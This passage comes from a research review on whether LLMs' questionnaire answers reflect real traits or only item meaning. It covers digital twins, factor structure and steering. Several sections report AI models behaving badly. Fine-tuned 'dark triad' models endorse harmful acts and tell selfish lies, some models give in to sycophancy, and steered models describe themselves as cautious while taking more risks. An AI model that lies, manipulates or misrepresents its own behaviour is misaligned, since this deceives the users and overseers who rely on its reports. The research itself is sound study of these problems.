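In the studies with a semantic baseline, models mostly filled gaps in real people's answers. Premise 3 also has implications for the answers models give to a whole questionnaire. In the toy model described earlier, the correlation between two items depends only on their similarity in meaning and on noise. If item meaning alone shapes a language model's answers in this way, three predictions follow:

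1. The factor structure should survive when the prompt says nothing useful about the person, because two items are equally similar whoever answers them. Something still has to make the answers vary, or there are no correlations to factor.
2. Loadings should follow the similarities between items, even where people's answers do not.
3. The same factors should appear in different models, because all of them read the same sentences.

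We would learn more from a failed prediction than from a successful one, because a model that had memorised the scoring key or had learned how people's traits correlate would also keep the same factors without information about the person.

### Profiles with little relevant information

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) comes closest to testing the first prediction. A digital twin is a language model instructed to answer as a particular person, using data about them. Zhang and Ma used data from 2,058 Americans and had each twin answer the 44-item BFI. They gave four models seven different inputs. The most detailed contained demographic facts, the person's results on many other psychological tests, and their answers to 17 decision tasks, such as problems about sunk costs. The least detailed contained only the demographic facts or only the decision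 tasks.

Zhang and Ma used a network method instead of factor analysis. It links two items if their answers still correlate when all other items are held constant, then finds groups of closely linked items. They dropped items that did not stay in one group when they resampled the data, and checked whether the remaining groups matched the Big Five. The table also shows how closely the twins' Big Five scores reproduced the human pattern of correlations with the other psychological tests.

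| Model | Inputs with all five groups intact (of 7) | Match with other tests, full input | Demographics only | Decision tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 7 | .98 | .72 | .26 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 | .96 | .55 | .25 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 3 | .98 | .71 | .30 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 1 | .98 | .71 | .23 |

Gemma's results fit the prediction well. When it was given only a person's results on the decision tasks, the relationships between its Big Five scores and the other tests barely resembled the human ones, yet all 44 items fell into the five expected groups. Gpt-oss-120b reproduced the five groups with both of the least detailed inputs, but with three of the more detailed ones, some items fell outside their expected groups or a group split. Each of DeepSeek's failures was due to a single item, "prefers work that is routine". Qwen's results fit the prediction worst, because the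 whole agreeableness group disappeared when it was given only the decision-task results.

These results may make the models look more human-like than they are, because the method looks for one grouping that holds for people and twins together. Zhang and Ma also pooled the four models' data, without any human answers, to compare the models with each other. With the full input, the answers formed the five groups, and every item was in the expected one. Demographic facts alone gave six groups, because agreeableness split in two. The decision tasks alone also gave six, because the reverse-keyed conscientiousness items, such as "is easily distracted", formed their own group. Embeddings of Big Five items also tend to group negatively phrased statements, so this last split is compatible with an explanation from meaning.

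None of the seven inputs was empty, and a model may associate being 60 with a certain level of conscientiousness. The first prediction holds for one model and partly for the others, but the BFI is also the questionnaire that models appear to have memorised best, and a memorised scoring key would have the same effect.

A second data set, from 702 Americans who took the 60-item NEO-FFI, is less informative. The participants' own answers did not form clean Big Five groups. The twins' answers matched the expected groups only after some items were dropped, and in one case lost agreeableness altogether.

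### How much structure a profile can supply

*Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, October 2026) tests the prediction another way, by working out how much structure the information in a profile could produce by itself. It follows up their August audit of simulated respondents, *Plausible but Not Valid*. Both audits use a Lithuanian survey in which 263 employees answered 68 items on work performance, engagement with work and attitudes to organisational change. The models answered as 100 of these employees, each described by eleven facts such as age, position and the intensity of recent change at work.

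Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted a regression that predicts each answer from the same facts, using data from the 163 employees whom the models did not simulate. They then calculated the correlations between items in its predictions and compared them with those in the human data. Across all 2,278 pairs of items, the two sets of correlations correlated at .23. The median for 47 ordinary language models was .73, and the real answers of the same 100 people reached .92. Most of the human-like pattern in the models' answers therefore goes beyond what these facts about a person support, and has to come from information the models have about the items or about people in general.

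The October audit also covers 14 decision models, a type that became widely available in autumn 2026. A decision model returns a probability for every point on the rating scale, separately for each item, and writes no text. Most of them are deterministic. Without a profile, the deterministic models gave the same 68 answers for all 100 respondents, so no correlations could be calculated. When the researchers instead drew answers at random from the probabilities, the answers varied but the items did not correlate, because each draw was independent.

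Ordinary language models keep some correlation between items even without a profile. One likely reason is that they write all 68 answers in a single text, where each answer can depend on the ones before it. Suppose a model's first answer x₁ is random with variance 1, and its answer to a second item leans on the first according to their similarity c:

x₂ = c · x₁ + √(1 − c²) · e

Here e is independent noise with variance 1. The second answer also has variance 1, and its correlation with the first is exactly c. So even when the first answer is arbitrary, the correlation between the answers follows item similarity, without any trait or information about a person.

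This could explain why Gemma's answers formed five groups even when the data it was given was almost irrelevant, since Zhang and Ma also put the questionnaire's items into one prompt. Repeating their study with one item per request would test this. If the groups then disappeared for the inputs with the least relevant information, consistency within a text would be the best explanation for them.

One comparison in the October audit is consistent with this. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Luna both as an ordinary language model and as a decision model. Item correlations matched the human ones at .57 for the language model, which wrote out all its answers, and at .34 for the decision model, which rated each item separately. The two versions also differed in the language of the profile and the amount of randomness, and may not be the same underlying model, so this comparison is only suggestive.

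### More coherent answers than people give

These studies mainly compare language models' answers with people's answers and with statistical models of people's answers. A direct test of the second prediction would compare the language models' loadings with embeddings of the items, but none of the studies focuses on that. Their evidence is therefore indirect, although we can still learn something about how language models answer from the ways they differ from people.

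On the BFI, no twin matched the human loadings under any input. More than half of the items differed significantly, often because they were more strongly tied to their group in the twins' answers than in people's. Better information about the person did not make the loadings human-like. For Gemma, 24 of the 44 loadings differed from the human ones with the decision tasks alone, and 35 differed with the full input. The full input may not have made the loadings worse, since more precise estimates also produce more significant differences. On the NEO-FFI, fewer than half of the remaining items differed.

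When Gemma had only demographic facts, for example, the link between "Prefers work that is routine" and the rest of openness was stronger than in people by .33, the largest difference for any item under that input. Many imaginative people like a predictable job, but a respondent who worked from the definition of openness would treat a taste for routine as a clear sign of low openness. The stronger link could come from either the item's meaning or a memorised key.

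The audits of work questionnaires found the same excess coherence on a larger scale. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, the standard deviation of the models' answers to an item was .55 of the human figure for work performance and .47 for work engagement in the median model, which is equivalent to 30 and 22 percent of the human variance. The October audit measured the correlations between items. The gap in the table is the average correlation between items of the same subscale minus the average between items of different subscales in the same questionnaire.

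| Measure | 263 people | The 100 people simulated | Median of 47 language models | Median of 14 decision models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between items | .22 | .25 | .36 | .28 |
| Variance on the largest dimension | 28% | 33% | 49% | 37% |
| Gap between same and different subscales | .16 | .15 | .17 | .11 |
| Tucker congruence with the 263 people | 1 | .97 | .82 | .67 |

*Plausible but Not Valid* attributes the high correlations partly to the low variance, but low variance alone does not raise correlations. Suppose that in people's answers, two items each have a variance of 2, half shared with the other item and half specific to the item. They correlate at .50. If a model's answers have a quarter of each kind of variance, the standard deviation is half as large and the correlation is still .50. If they instead have .4 of the shared variance and .1 of the specific variance,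 the standard deviation is again half as large, but the correlation rises to .80. The models' answers seem to lack the variation that is peculiar to one person and one item, such as the effect of a bad week or an odd reading of a word. The amplified correlations that Liu and colleagues found have a similar cause.

The toy model can reproduce some of this, because less noise in the answers raises its correlations. But lower noise multiplies all of them by the same factor. The rise from .22 to .36 is 64 percent, which should have widened the gap between same and different subscales from .16 to about .26, yet the gap was only .17. The comparison is rough, because each figure is a median over models and the gap is averaged over four questionnaires. Still, the models' answers look more like human answers with a constant added to every correlation than like human answers with the noise removed.

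A constant of this kind also explains how scales can merge while the gap between within-scale and between-scale correlations stays the same. Psychologists often check whether two scales are distinct by dividing the average correlation between their items by the average correlation within them, and a result above .85 counts as a failure. If the items of two scales correlate at .45 within and .37 between, the ratio is .82 and the scales pass. Adding .14 to every correlation raises these averages to .59 and .51 and the ratio to .86, so the scales fail. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, the models failed this check on 67 percent of pairs of subscales on average, compared with 33 percent for people.

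The general upward shift seems to reflect a favourable or unfavourable view of the whole employee, applied to engagement, performance and openness to change alike. It does not look like raw cosine similarity, which would make models agree with both of two opposed statements. The models in the August audit generally did not do that. The pattern is clearest in the decision models, where a single dimension accounted for between 52 and 85 percent of the variance in average predicted ratings. This suggests that the profile sets an overall level for each respondent and little else. An explanation from meaning could accommodate this, because whether a statement is flattering is part of its meaning. However, the measure of meaning would have to weight one direction heavily, and the published embedding results do not show that this weighting comes from language alone.

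The models' structure may also be less like the human one than a congruence of .82 suggests. Tucker congruence does not subtract the average loading, so if every item loads about .7 on a factor, shuffling the items still gives a value near 1. The August audit therefore compared the models' congruence with that of shuffled items. On work engagement, the models averaged .86 and shuffled items .76, and ten of the 37 models did no better than chance. On work performance, which includes a subscale on counterproductive behaviour, the averages were .83 and .37, and all 30 models for which the analysis reached a solution beat chance. So the models reproduce the division between good and bad conduct at work much more convincingly than the division of engagement into vigour, dedication and absorption.

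A human level of correlation does not guarantee human factors either. The items in GPT-5.4-mini's answers correlated at .23 on average, almost exactly the human figure, but its congruence was only .69. The items in MiniMax M3's answers correlated far too strongly, at .37, but its congruence was .87.

The data in *Plausible but Not Valid* do not support its suggestion that most of a language model's resemblance to people comes from the instrument itself. The suggestion is based on a Gaussian copula, a statistical model that reproduces the distributions and correlations of the answers it is fitted to. Fitted to the answers of the other 163 employees, the copula scored as well overall as the best language model. But because it was fitted to people's answers, its score shows that one group of employees resembles another and does not show how much of the structure is in the wording of the items.

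These audits are mainly about work, where similarity of meaning predicted people's answers much better than it did on the Big Five. If models' loadings follow item similarity anywhere, they should do so here. Embedding the 68 items and comparing their cosine similarities with the models' correlations would test the second prediction more directly than any of this evidence, and it would take little compute. The most useful pairs would be those where the cosine similarity differs most from the correlation in people's answers.

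### Different models as respondents

The third prediction has two versions. The weaker one is that all models playing the same set of characters should show the same factors. This is roughly true for Zhang and Ma's twins with the full input and less true with thin inputs. It was not true of the survey on study habits mentioned at the start, where the suggested number of factors ranged from four to seven across five models. In the August audit, the models resembled each other about as much as they resembled people (.73 against .71 on a score that combines item averages, correlations and other statistics). If shared reading of the items were the main influence, we would expect the models to resemble each other clearly more than they resemble people.

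In the stronger version, each model is a respondent, and the differences between models should group the items by meaning. Statements about parties would form one factor and statements about tidiness another. Plisiecki and colleagues have the most data on this, from the 50 models and 45 questionnaires described earlier, but they found one large component that spanned most of the questionnaires. It accounted for 47.1 percent of the variance, the next component for 12.0 percent and the third for 6.8 percent. Of the 45 scores, 32 correlated with the largest component at more than .50 in absolute value. The correlations were strongest for questionnaires on empathy (.95), mindfulness (.94) and difficulty in regulating emotions (.93), and nearly as strong for need for closure, a dislike of uncertainty (.91).

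Single items make the conflict with similarity plainer. "When I'm upset, my emotions feel overwhelming" correlated with the component at .817. So did an item about considering one's colleagues to be friends, at .809. Two variables that both correlate this highly with a third cannot be unrelated. Their own correlation must be at least

.817 × .809 − √[(1 − .817²)(1 − .809²)] = .32

provided the same models answered both items. The sentences have little in common, and there is no obvious reason why people who feel overwhelmed should have more friends at work. What the items do share is that each attributes a human life to the respondent.

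Plisiecki and colleagues tested the role of meaning in two ways. First, they averaged the embeddings of the words in each of 1,324 items and used the result to predict how strongly the item correlates with the component. This explained 6.9 percent of the variance. Items predicted to correlate positively had meanings close to words such as "dizziness", "trembling" and "despair", while items at the opposite end had meanings close to "membership" and "catering". The 21 percent for the human Big Five concerned correlations between items, so the two figures are not comparable. The 6.9 percent probably understates the role of meaning, because averaging word embeddings ignores word order and represents negation poorly.

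Second, three psychology interns who did not know the hypothesis rated items on six properties. For 289 items, the ratings together explained 22.1 percent of the variance. Statements about inner life tended to correlate positively with the component. Socially desirable statements tended to correlate negatively with it, and this link was stronger. Models that score high on the component therefore agree more readily with claims about feelings and sensations and less readily with flattering claims. These properties are in a sense part of an item's meaning, since a reader can tell from a sentence whether it is flattering. But similarity between items does not predict that these two properties should matter so much more than sociability or tidiness, because they matter only if models differ in how they respond to them.

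A general tendency to agree would not explain the component, because many items correlate negatively with it. Plisiecki and colleagues tentatively suggest that developers train models to be agreeable and also not to present themselves as human. They also point out that large differences between models from the same developer make a deliberate policy less likely.

The main analysis used only one score per questionnaire, so Big Five traits such as extraversion and conscientiousness could not emerge as separate components. In a preliminary step, they analysed the 60 items of the BFI-2, a newer version of the BFI, using the 39 models that answered every item. The usual rule for choosing the number of components gave 11. This does not support five components, but the rule is unreliable with so few models. For a 100-item questionnaire answered in full by 31 models, it gave 30, the most the method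 allowed.

Factors in models' answers do not necessarily reflect traits, as one of the 45 questionnaires shows. It has eight statements about "gavagai", a made-up word that psychologists use to test whether a questionnaire can produce tidy statistics even when it measures nothing. The answers of 45 models gave two factors. Since gavagai isn't a real trait that models could differ in, the factors must come from the rest of the wording or from habits of answering.

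Sühr, Dorner and colleagues had already reported in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) that the human five-factor structure does not hold in models' answers. Plisiecki and colleagues cite this result as a reason to doubt that human dimensions transfer to models. The component they found themselves adds to that doubt, as do the five factors that Contreras found, which concerned the habits of chatbots. This evidence contradicts both the strong version of the third prediction and the idea that models differ from each other in the way people do.

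### Why personas give human-like factors

Human-like factors have appeared mainly in studies where one model plays many different people, and the match is only partial. Where each row of data is a different model answering for itself, the main dimensions found so far are not human ones. In the toy model, the two designs can give such different results with the same items because they differ in the matrix S, which describes how respondents differ. With personas, S describes differences between the characters the model portrays, which resemble differences between people because the model was trained on a great deal of text about people. Across models, S describes differences in training, and there is no particular reason for these to match human dimensions such as extraversion or conscientiousness.

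The audits show quite directly how the persona affects answers. *Plausible but Not Valid* changed only an employee's position in the profile, from manager to non-manager or the reverse, and the answers moved by .49 human standard deviations on average. The real difference between managers and others was .46. Changing the employee's gender moved the answers by .06, and real men and women did not differ significantly. One word in the prompt thus brought in associations about managers that affected answers on engagement, performance and attitudes to change. Items that move together when the word changes will correlate across respondents, whatever the model's own dispositions are.

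Even a persona with little information can have this effect. Zhang and Ma point out that a single detail, such as an age of 65, can introduce assumptions about retirement, health and income that are not in the prompt. This helps to explain why the decision tasks were enough for Gemma. The tasks gave each twin a different starting point, and the model could fill in the rest of the character from what it had learned about people in training and from its own earlier answers.

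The data behind the August audit would allow a cleaner comparison of the two designs, because 37 models answered the same 68 items in the roles of the same 100 employees. One could factor the differences between employees within each model, then average each model's answers over the employees and factor the differences between models. With only 37 rows, the second analysis could support no more than a few broad dimensions. But the items, language and instructions would be identical in both analyses, so any difference between the two sets of factors would have to come from whether the rows were employees or models.

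## Whether semantic structure and latent traits exclude each other

Human-like factors in a model's answers don't settle whether the model has traits. Explaining those factors by the meaning of the items may not rule out traits either. To conclude that it does, one must assume that meaning leaves nothing for a trait to explain, and that assumption is open to objections, including one that applies to people.

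### Human answers follow meaning too

People's answers also follow the meaning of the items. If this ruled out a model's answers as evidence of traits, it would seem to rule out people's answers too, and few psychologists would accept that people do not differ in anxiety.

Premise 4 does apply to people. To the extent that meaning alone would group the items, finding the same groups in people's answers is weak evidence of traits. But psychologists also have some evidence that cannot come from item meaning. Suppose Anna and her sister both rate Anna 5 on "I get upset easily", while Ben and his flatmate both rate Ben 2. All four read the same sentence. Its meaning may explain why Anna gives a similar answer to "I get irritated easily", but not why she and her sister both rate her higher than Ben and his flatmate rate him. The explanation has to be something about Anna and Ben, even if it is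 only what they have told other people about themselves.

Behaviour is the other main support for latent traits, though the correlations are lower than one might expect. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that in people, a broad trait rarely correlates with a specific behaviour at more than .20, while intending to do a particular thing correlates with doing it at about .47. A correlation of .20 accounts for only 4 percent of the variance in behaviour. However, a trait is supposed to show over many occasions. If a trait score correlates at .20 with any single act, and the acts correlate with each other at .10, the score will correlate at .53 with the average of 20 acts.

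Some of the human evidence also comes from other questionnaires. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, gave 318 people personality tests, gambling games, moral dilemmas and opportunities to lie. They predicted psychopathy scores best, using age, gender and two scales from an empathy questionnaire. These explained 54 percent of the variance in the 277 people with complete data, and none of the behavioural tasks contributed to the prediction.

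People's answers also differ from models' answers in a way that weakens the comparison. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separate a respondent's trait level from response bias, a tendency towards one end of the scale whatever the item. A trait moves ratings of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items in opposite directions, while a bias moves them in the same direction. If trait and bias are independent, the covariance between respondents' average forward rating and average reverse rating is

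variance of the bias − variance of the trait

Across the Big Five, the correlation between these averages was between −.82 and −.69 in 20,993 people, and between +.61 and +.81 in 56 models. Meyer and colleagues attribute 81 to 90 percent of the differences between models to bias towards one end of the scale. For people the figure is 9 to 16 percent, and most of the differences are in how they describe themselves. The sample included many small models, and the pattern was weaker in the ten proprietary ones. Even so, the two kinds of data differ on this test, and the objection depends on their being alike.

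### Whose traits the language records

The lexical hypothesis behind the Big Five holds that English has words such as "talkative" and "reliable" because people really differ in these ways. If so, the semantic structure of a questionnaire reflects traits, and finding that structure in people's answers is not evidence against the traits. *Deep Lexical Hypothesis* states that personality structure extracted from text is closer to the original, semantic version of the hypothesis than survey data is.

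This objection is a good one for people, and it is a reason not to read premise 1 as an argument against human personality traits. It has less force for models, because the traits recorded in the texts would be those of the people who wrote them and the people they wrote about. Similarly, the algorithm that linked rain to wet lawns had learned something true about lawns, not about itself. A record of how people differ also gives only the dimensions along which they differ. It may show that anxious people tend to be moody, but not how anxious a particular model is, or whether "anxious" applies to models at all.

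However, the human origin of semantic structure does not settle whether a model has acquired a trait. Training on human text could lead a model to write as an anxious person would. If it did so consistently across users and tasks, it would be reasonable to call this a disposition of the model, even though it learned the pattern from people, who also pick up habits from each other.

### A disposition that works through meaning

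Semantic structure and a latent trait can both be part of one explanation. Suppose developers train some models to be more cautious than others. Caution can affect an answer only if the model first recognizes that a sentence or task involves risk. The ratings of "I avoid danger" and "I check twice before I act" would then rise and fall together across models because the statements have related meanings and the models differ in caution, and neither reason would be enough alone. Likewise, in the toy model described earlier, a trait adds the most covariance to items whose meanings lie in the trait's direction.

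Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, give a way to look for such a trait. They define a construct as a postulated attribute of people that test performance is assumed to reflect. Its meaning comes from statements that people who have it will, with some probability, act in a certain way in a certain situation. For example, they imagine a test that correlates at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. It also correlates at .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at .55 with how much painful electric shocks disrupt thinking, which fits anxiety. It hardly correlates with social class or vocational aims, which counts against ambition.

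Cronbach and Meehl call the full set of these relations a nomological network, or network of laws. For a model's caution, the network might link caution scores to turning down ambiguous requests, asking before deleting files and stopping early in a gambling game. Caution scores should also be unrelated to some things, such as a habit of choosing high numbers.

Arnulf and colleagues think many of psychology's networks are semantic networks, in which the variables are related because their definitions overlap. They say researchers measure descriptions and mistake them for the things described. They add that one cannot tell from a semantic network whether any statement in it is true, so testing a claim requires other kinds of information. According to Yanitski and Westbury, Uher (2025) similarly argues that answers on rating scales are judgments of verbal statements rather than measurements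 of what the statements describe, and calls confusing the two psychology's cardinal error.

Both critiques support premise 4 for people and models. They are most damaging when every part of a network is another questionnaire, and much less damaging when one part is a physical sign such as sweating palms. Neither implies that the phenomena behind the ratings don't exist, so neither supports inferring "no traits" from "no evidence of traits".

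Under the causal account of validity mentioned earlier, from *The concept of validity* by Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, the attribute itself must cause the differences in scores, so a network of correlations is not enough. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, by the same researchers, argues that a model of differences between people does not describe the causes at work within any one person. By the same reasoning, a clean factor across 50 language models would not show that any one of them contains a corresponding mechanism. The direct test is to change the supposed disposition and see whether the answers change. Psychologists can seldom do this with people, but researchers can retrain a language model or alter its internal activity.

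A disposition that works through meaning should therefore show up in behaviour as well as in ratings, and changing it should change both.

### Questionnaire profiles and the replies models favour

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025, revised in 2026), Woojung Song, Dongmin Choi and colleagues compared two profiles for each of eight open models. They drew one from the model's ratings on long and short questionnaires about Schwartz's values and the Big Five, and the other from the replies it favoured in ordinary conversations.

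For the second profile, the researchers used 104 real messages from chatbot logs and advice forums, each with five ready-made replies. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking. A reply counted towards a value or trait if these ratings correlated at .30 or more with people's scores for it. The researchers then computed how probable each model found each reply, and averaged the log probabilities for each value and trait. This measures what a model would tend to write, although the model doesn't write freely. The replies were plausible, since the most probable of the five typically ranked fourth when compared with ten replies that the model had generated itself.

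A model's values and traits mostly ranked in the same order on the long and short questionnaires, with average rank correlations of .74 for values and .77 for traits. The average correlations between questionnaires and replies were lower, at .31 and .28 for values and .26 and .11 for traits. With only five traits to rank, the correlations for individual models ranged from −.80 to .90 on the short Big Five questionnaire.

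The researchers also asked whether items for the same trait receive similar scores. In a model's questionnaire ratings, the value or trait an item belongs to explained about half of the variance between items. In the replies, it explained no more than chance. They suspected that questionnaire items reveal what they measure. Seven of the models usually identified the value or trait a questionnaire item belonged to, with an average F1 score of .69 to .83 depending on the questionnaire. For the replies, the score was .05 to .11 depending on the model. In text embeddings, questionnaire items for the same trait or value were also more similar to each other than to other items, but replies for the same trait or value were not.

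The researchers tested this explanation by rewording all 84 items of the long questionnaires. For example, they changed "is talkative" to "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The table includes the eighth model, so its recognition figures differ slightly from those above.

| Measure | Values, original | Values, reworded | Big Five, original | Big Five, reworded |
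|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models recognise what the item measures (F1) | .70 | .63 | .85 | .68 |
| Embedding is closest to the right definition (share of items) | .775 | .425 | .773 | .477 |
| Variance between items explained by value or trait | .526 | .432 | .492 | .241 |

For the Big Five, the rewording halved the consistency of the ratings in all eight models. For values, the drop was smaller and could be chance (p = .078). The Big Five result is some of the best experimental evidence for premise 3, because the researchers changed how openly the items state their subject and the structure in the answers weakened. People's answers to concrete items may also be less consistent, so human answers to the reworded items would be a useful comparison.

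The complete lack of structure in the models' replies is weaker evidence than it seems, because people showed only a little structure on the same replies. When the researchers scored the replies by people's ratings, values explained 8.4 percent of the variance, compared with 2.3 percent by chance. People's questionnaire scores did predict which replies they identified with, so a link between the two measures is possible.

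The replies are also a poor test of a disposition that works through meaning. A reply counts as agreeable because agreeable people identified with it, and the models could hardly detect any link to agreeableness in the text. A model inclined to favour agreeable content would therefore have little basis for favouring those replies. The study shows that questionnaire scores poorly predict what these models tend to write, but it doesn't show that the models have no tendencies.

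One of its results even suggests that they do. The researchers compared four pairs of models, each made up of one model before and after instruction tuning, which trains it to follow instructions. Tuning changed which values the replies favoured in similar ways across the pairs (an average cosine of .78), but these changes were unrelated to the changes in questionnaire scores (−.10). Instruction tuning seems to have given the models a common leaning that the questionnaire missed, though a new preference for replies of a certain length or style might produce the same result.

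### Differences between models that observers can see

Contreras ran the most relevant test across models, because his questionnaire asks about chatbots' own habits and so does not depend on human traits. He collected 2,500 replies from the 25 models to everyday requests, and 151 people rated a sample of the replies for the same five factors. The correlation between the models' self-descriptions and people's ratings averaged .09 (95 percent interval −.07 to .18). It was .40 for verbosity, but even that estimate is uncertain with only 25 models.

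Unreliable ratings can't explain the low average. People and a panel of judge models rated the replies separately, and their agreement about how the 25 models behave averaged .51. Agreement was .63 for guardedness (caution and readiness to refuse), yet models' descriptions of their own guardedness correlated at −.14 with people's ratings. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded.

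Observers saw differences in caution that were consistent enough for two kinds of rater to agree on them. This makes it harder to infer from the failure of questionnaires that models have no dispositions. The differences may not persist outside the 20 prompts, but they are better candidates for traits than anything in the self-descriptions.

Other comparisons also find a weak link between self-report and behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that models' stable Big Five scores did not consistently predict their choices in behavioural tasks. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) turned questionnaire statements into scenarios, tested 25 models on both, and still found that self-reports predicted behaviour poorly. Some inconsistency is reasonable, since a model whose answers describe it as putting other people's views first should not do so when a view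 is harmful.

### Intentions and actions in separate conversations

Results are better when the questions concern a specific action. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues compared the Big Five with questions about what a model intends to do in a particular task, such as "I intend to flip cards carefully". They tested 11 models on a card game with a risk of loss, sycophancy (giving in to pressure from others), stating confidence honestly, and implicit bias. The table gives the average correlations for the first three.

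| Task | Big Five, same conversation | Specific questions, same conversation | Specific questions, separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest confidence | about .06 | .67 | .53 |
| Sycophancy | about .07 | .47 | −.07 |
| Card game | about .06 | .22 | .12 |

In a shared conversation, the specific questions predicted behavior about as well as they do in people. But the model could then read its stated intention while acting, which seems to explain the whole correlation on sycophancy. When the conversations were separate, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation overall (.65 and .66). On implicit bias the correlation was negative in both conditions, so runs in which a model expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias tended to produce more stereotyped answers.

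The positive results for honesty are evidence that self-report can predict behaviour, but they don't quite show a lasting trait. Each correlation is calculated across about 54 runs of one model, with different random seeds, temperatures and system prompts. A disposition that stays the same in every run cannot produce a correlation across runs, just as a constant leaning cancels out in the toy model. The matched runs in separate conversations also shared a system prompt, which could have affected both the answers and the actions.

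Evidence from persona prompting has the same weakness. Wang, Zou and Jiang (2025) report in *Generative Personality Simulation via Theory-Informed Structured Interview* that personalities simulated from interviews predict personality-related behaviour. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) cites earlier work in which prompted personalities carried over to short scenarios and social media posts. These results show that a model can keep up a character across tasks, but the character comes from the prompt, and another prompt would replace it.

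### Changing a model from the inside

Researchers can apply Borsboom's causal test by steering a model, which means adding a fixed pattern of numbers, called a direction, to its internal activity while it runs. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They tested the same directions on risk-taking in two gambling games and on self-report in two questionnaires. The table shows how often steering had a clearly larger effect than random directions did. Each case is one method of finding a direction, applied to one model and one game or questionnaire.

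| Source of the direction | Changed behaviour | Changed self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-takers or Big Five profiles | 0 of 40 cases | 31 of 40 cases |
| The model's own choices in a game | 16 of 16 cases | Weak and inconsistent |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a game | 11 of 16 cases | 24 of 32 cases |

The top row is the most damaging for trait questionnaires. Something inside these models causes their answers about risk, but changing it does not change how they gamble. On Borsboom's account, the questionnaires would measure a readiness to describe oneself as a risk-taker. The directions from task instructions appear to affect both self-report and gambling, but only 32 percent of their effect on behaviour remained once the researchers removed superficial cues, mainly words about quantity such as "as many as possible". The researchers also combined a direction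 that changes behaviour with one that changes self-report, to make models describe themselves as cautious while taking more risks, or the reverse. This worked in 69 to 89 percent of attempts, depending on the model.

A direction taken from a model's own choices in one game kept only 7 percent of its effect in the other. That looks more like two separate habits than a general tendency to take risks. In people, too, risk-taking varies between areas of life, although it also has a general component. The study covers one trait in fairly small models, and a search for single directions could miss a disposition that takes a more complicated form.

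*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found Big Five directions in a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. Steering with them shifted its questionnaire answers, but other text in the prompt easily overrode the effect, so any trait these directions represent would not count as lasting.

Further training (fine-tuning) has given more positive results. Lulla and colleagues trained seven base models, on as few as 36 items, to answer questionnaires on manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy in the most extreme way. They then tested the models on moral dilemmas, on opportunities to lie for gain, and on a questionnaire that shared no items with the training set. Training for manipulativeness raised the models' scores for it on the new questionnaire from 2.73 to 4.22. Models trained on all three traits endorsed harmful acts that no ordinary moral view would allow. They did so in 44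 percent of cases, up from 22 percent, and told selfish lies in 48 percent, up from 34 percent.

The training consisted only of agreeing or disagreeing with statements, so the models must have connected the items with lying and harm through what the items mean or what they had learned about such people. A disposition that works through meaning should behave this way, so the result shows that semantic structure and a disposition can occur together. However, the dilemmas and lying tests were short written scenarios with a choice of answers, which made them similar to questionnaires. The training was also imprecise, since every version scored highest on manipulativeness, including those trained for narcissism or psychopathy. The models may have learned to play a generally bad character. The experiment also doesn't show that models have human-like dispositions before researchers install them.

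Betley and colleagues (2025) worked in the opposite direction. They found, as Kocielnik, Song and colleagues report, that fine-tuning on risky choices can lead models to describe themselves as risk-seeking. The behaviour changes first and the self-description follows, as a valid questionnaire requires. A stronger study would train models on one kind of risk, then test their choices about unrelated risks and their answers to newly written items in separate conversations. If the choices and answers changed together, while answers about tidiness or sociability stayed the same, the result would meet both Cronbach and Meehl's and Borsboom's standards of validity, even if the answers closely followed the meaning of the items.
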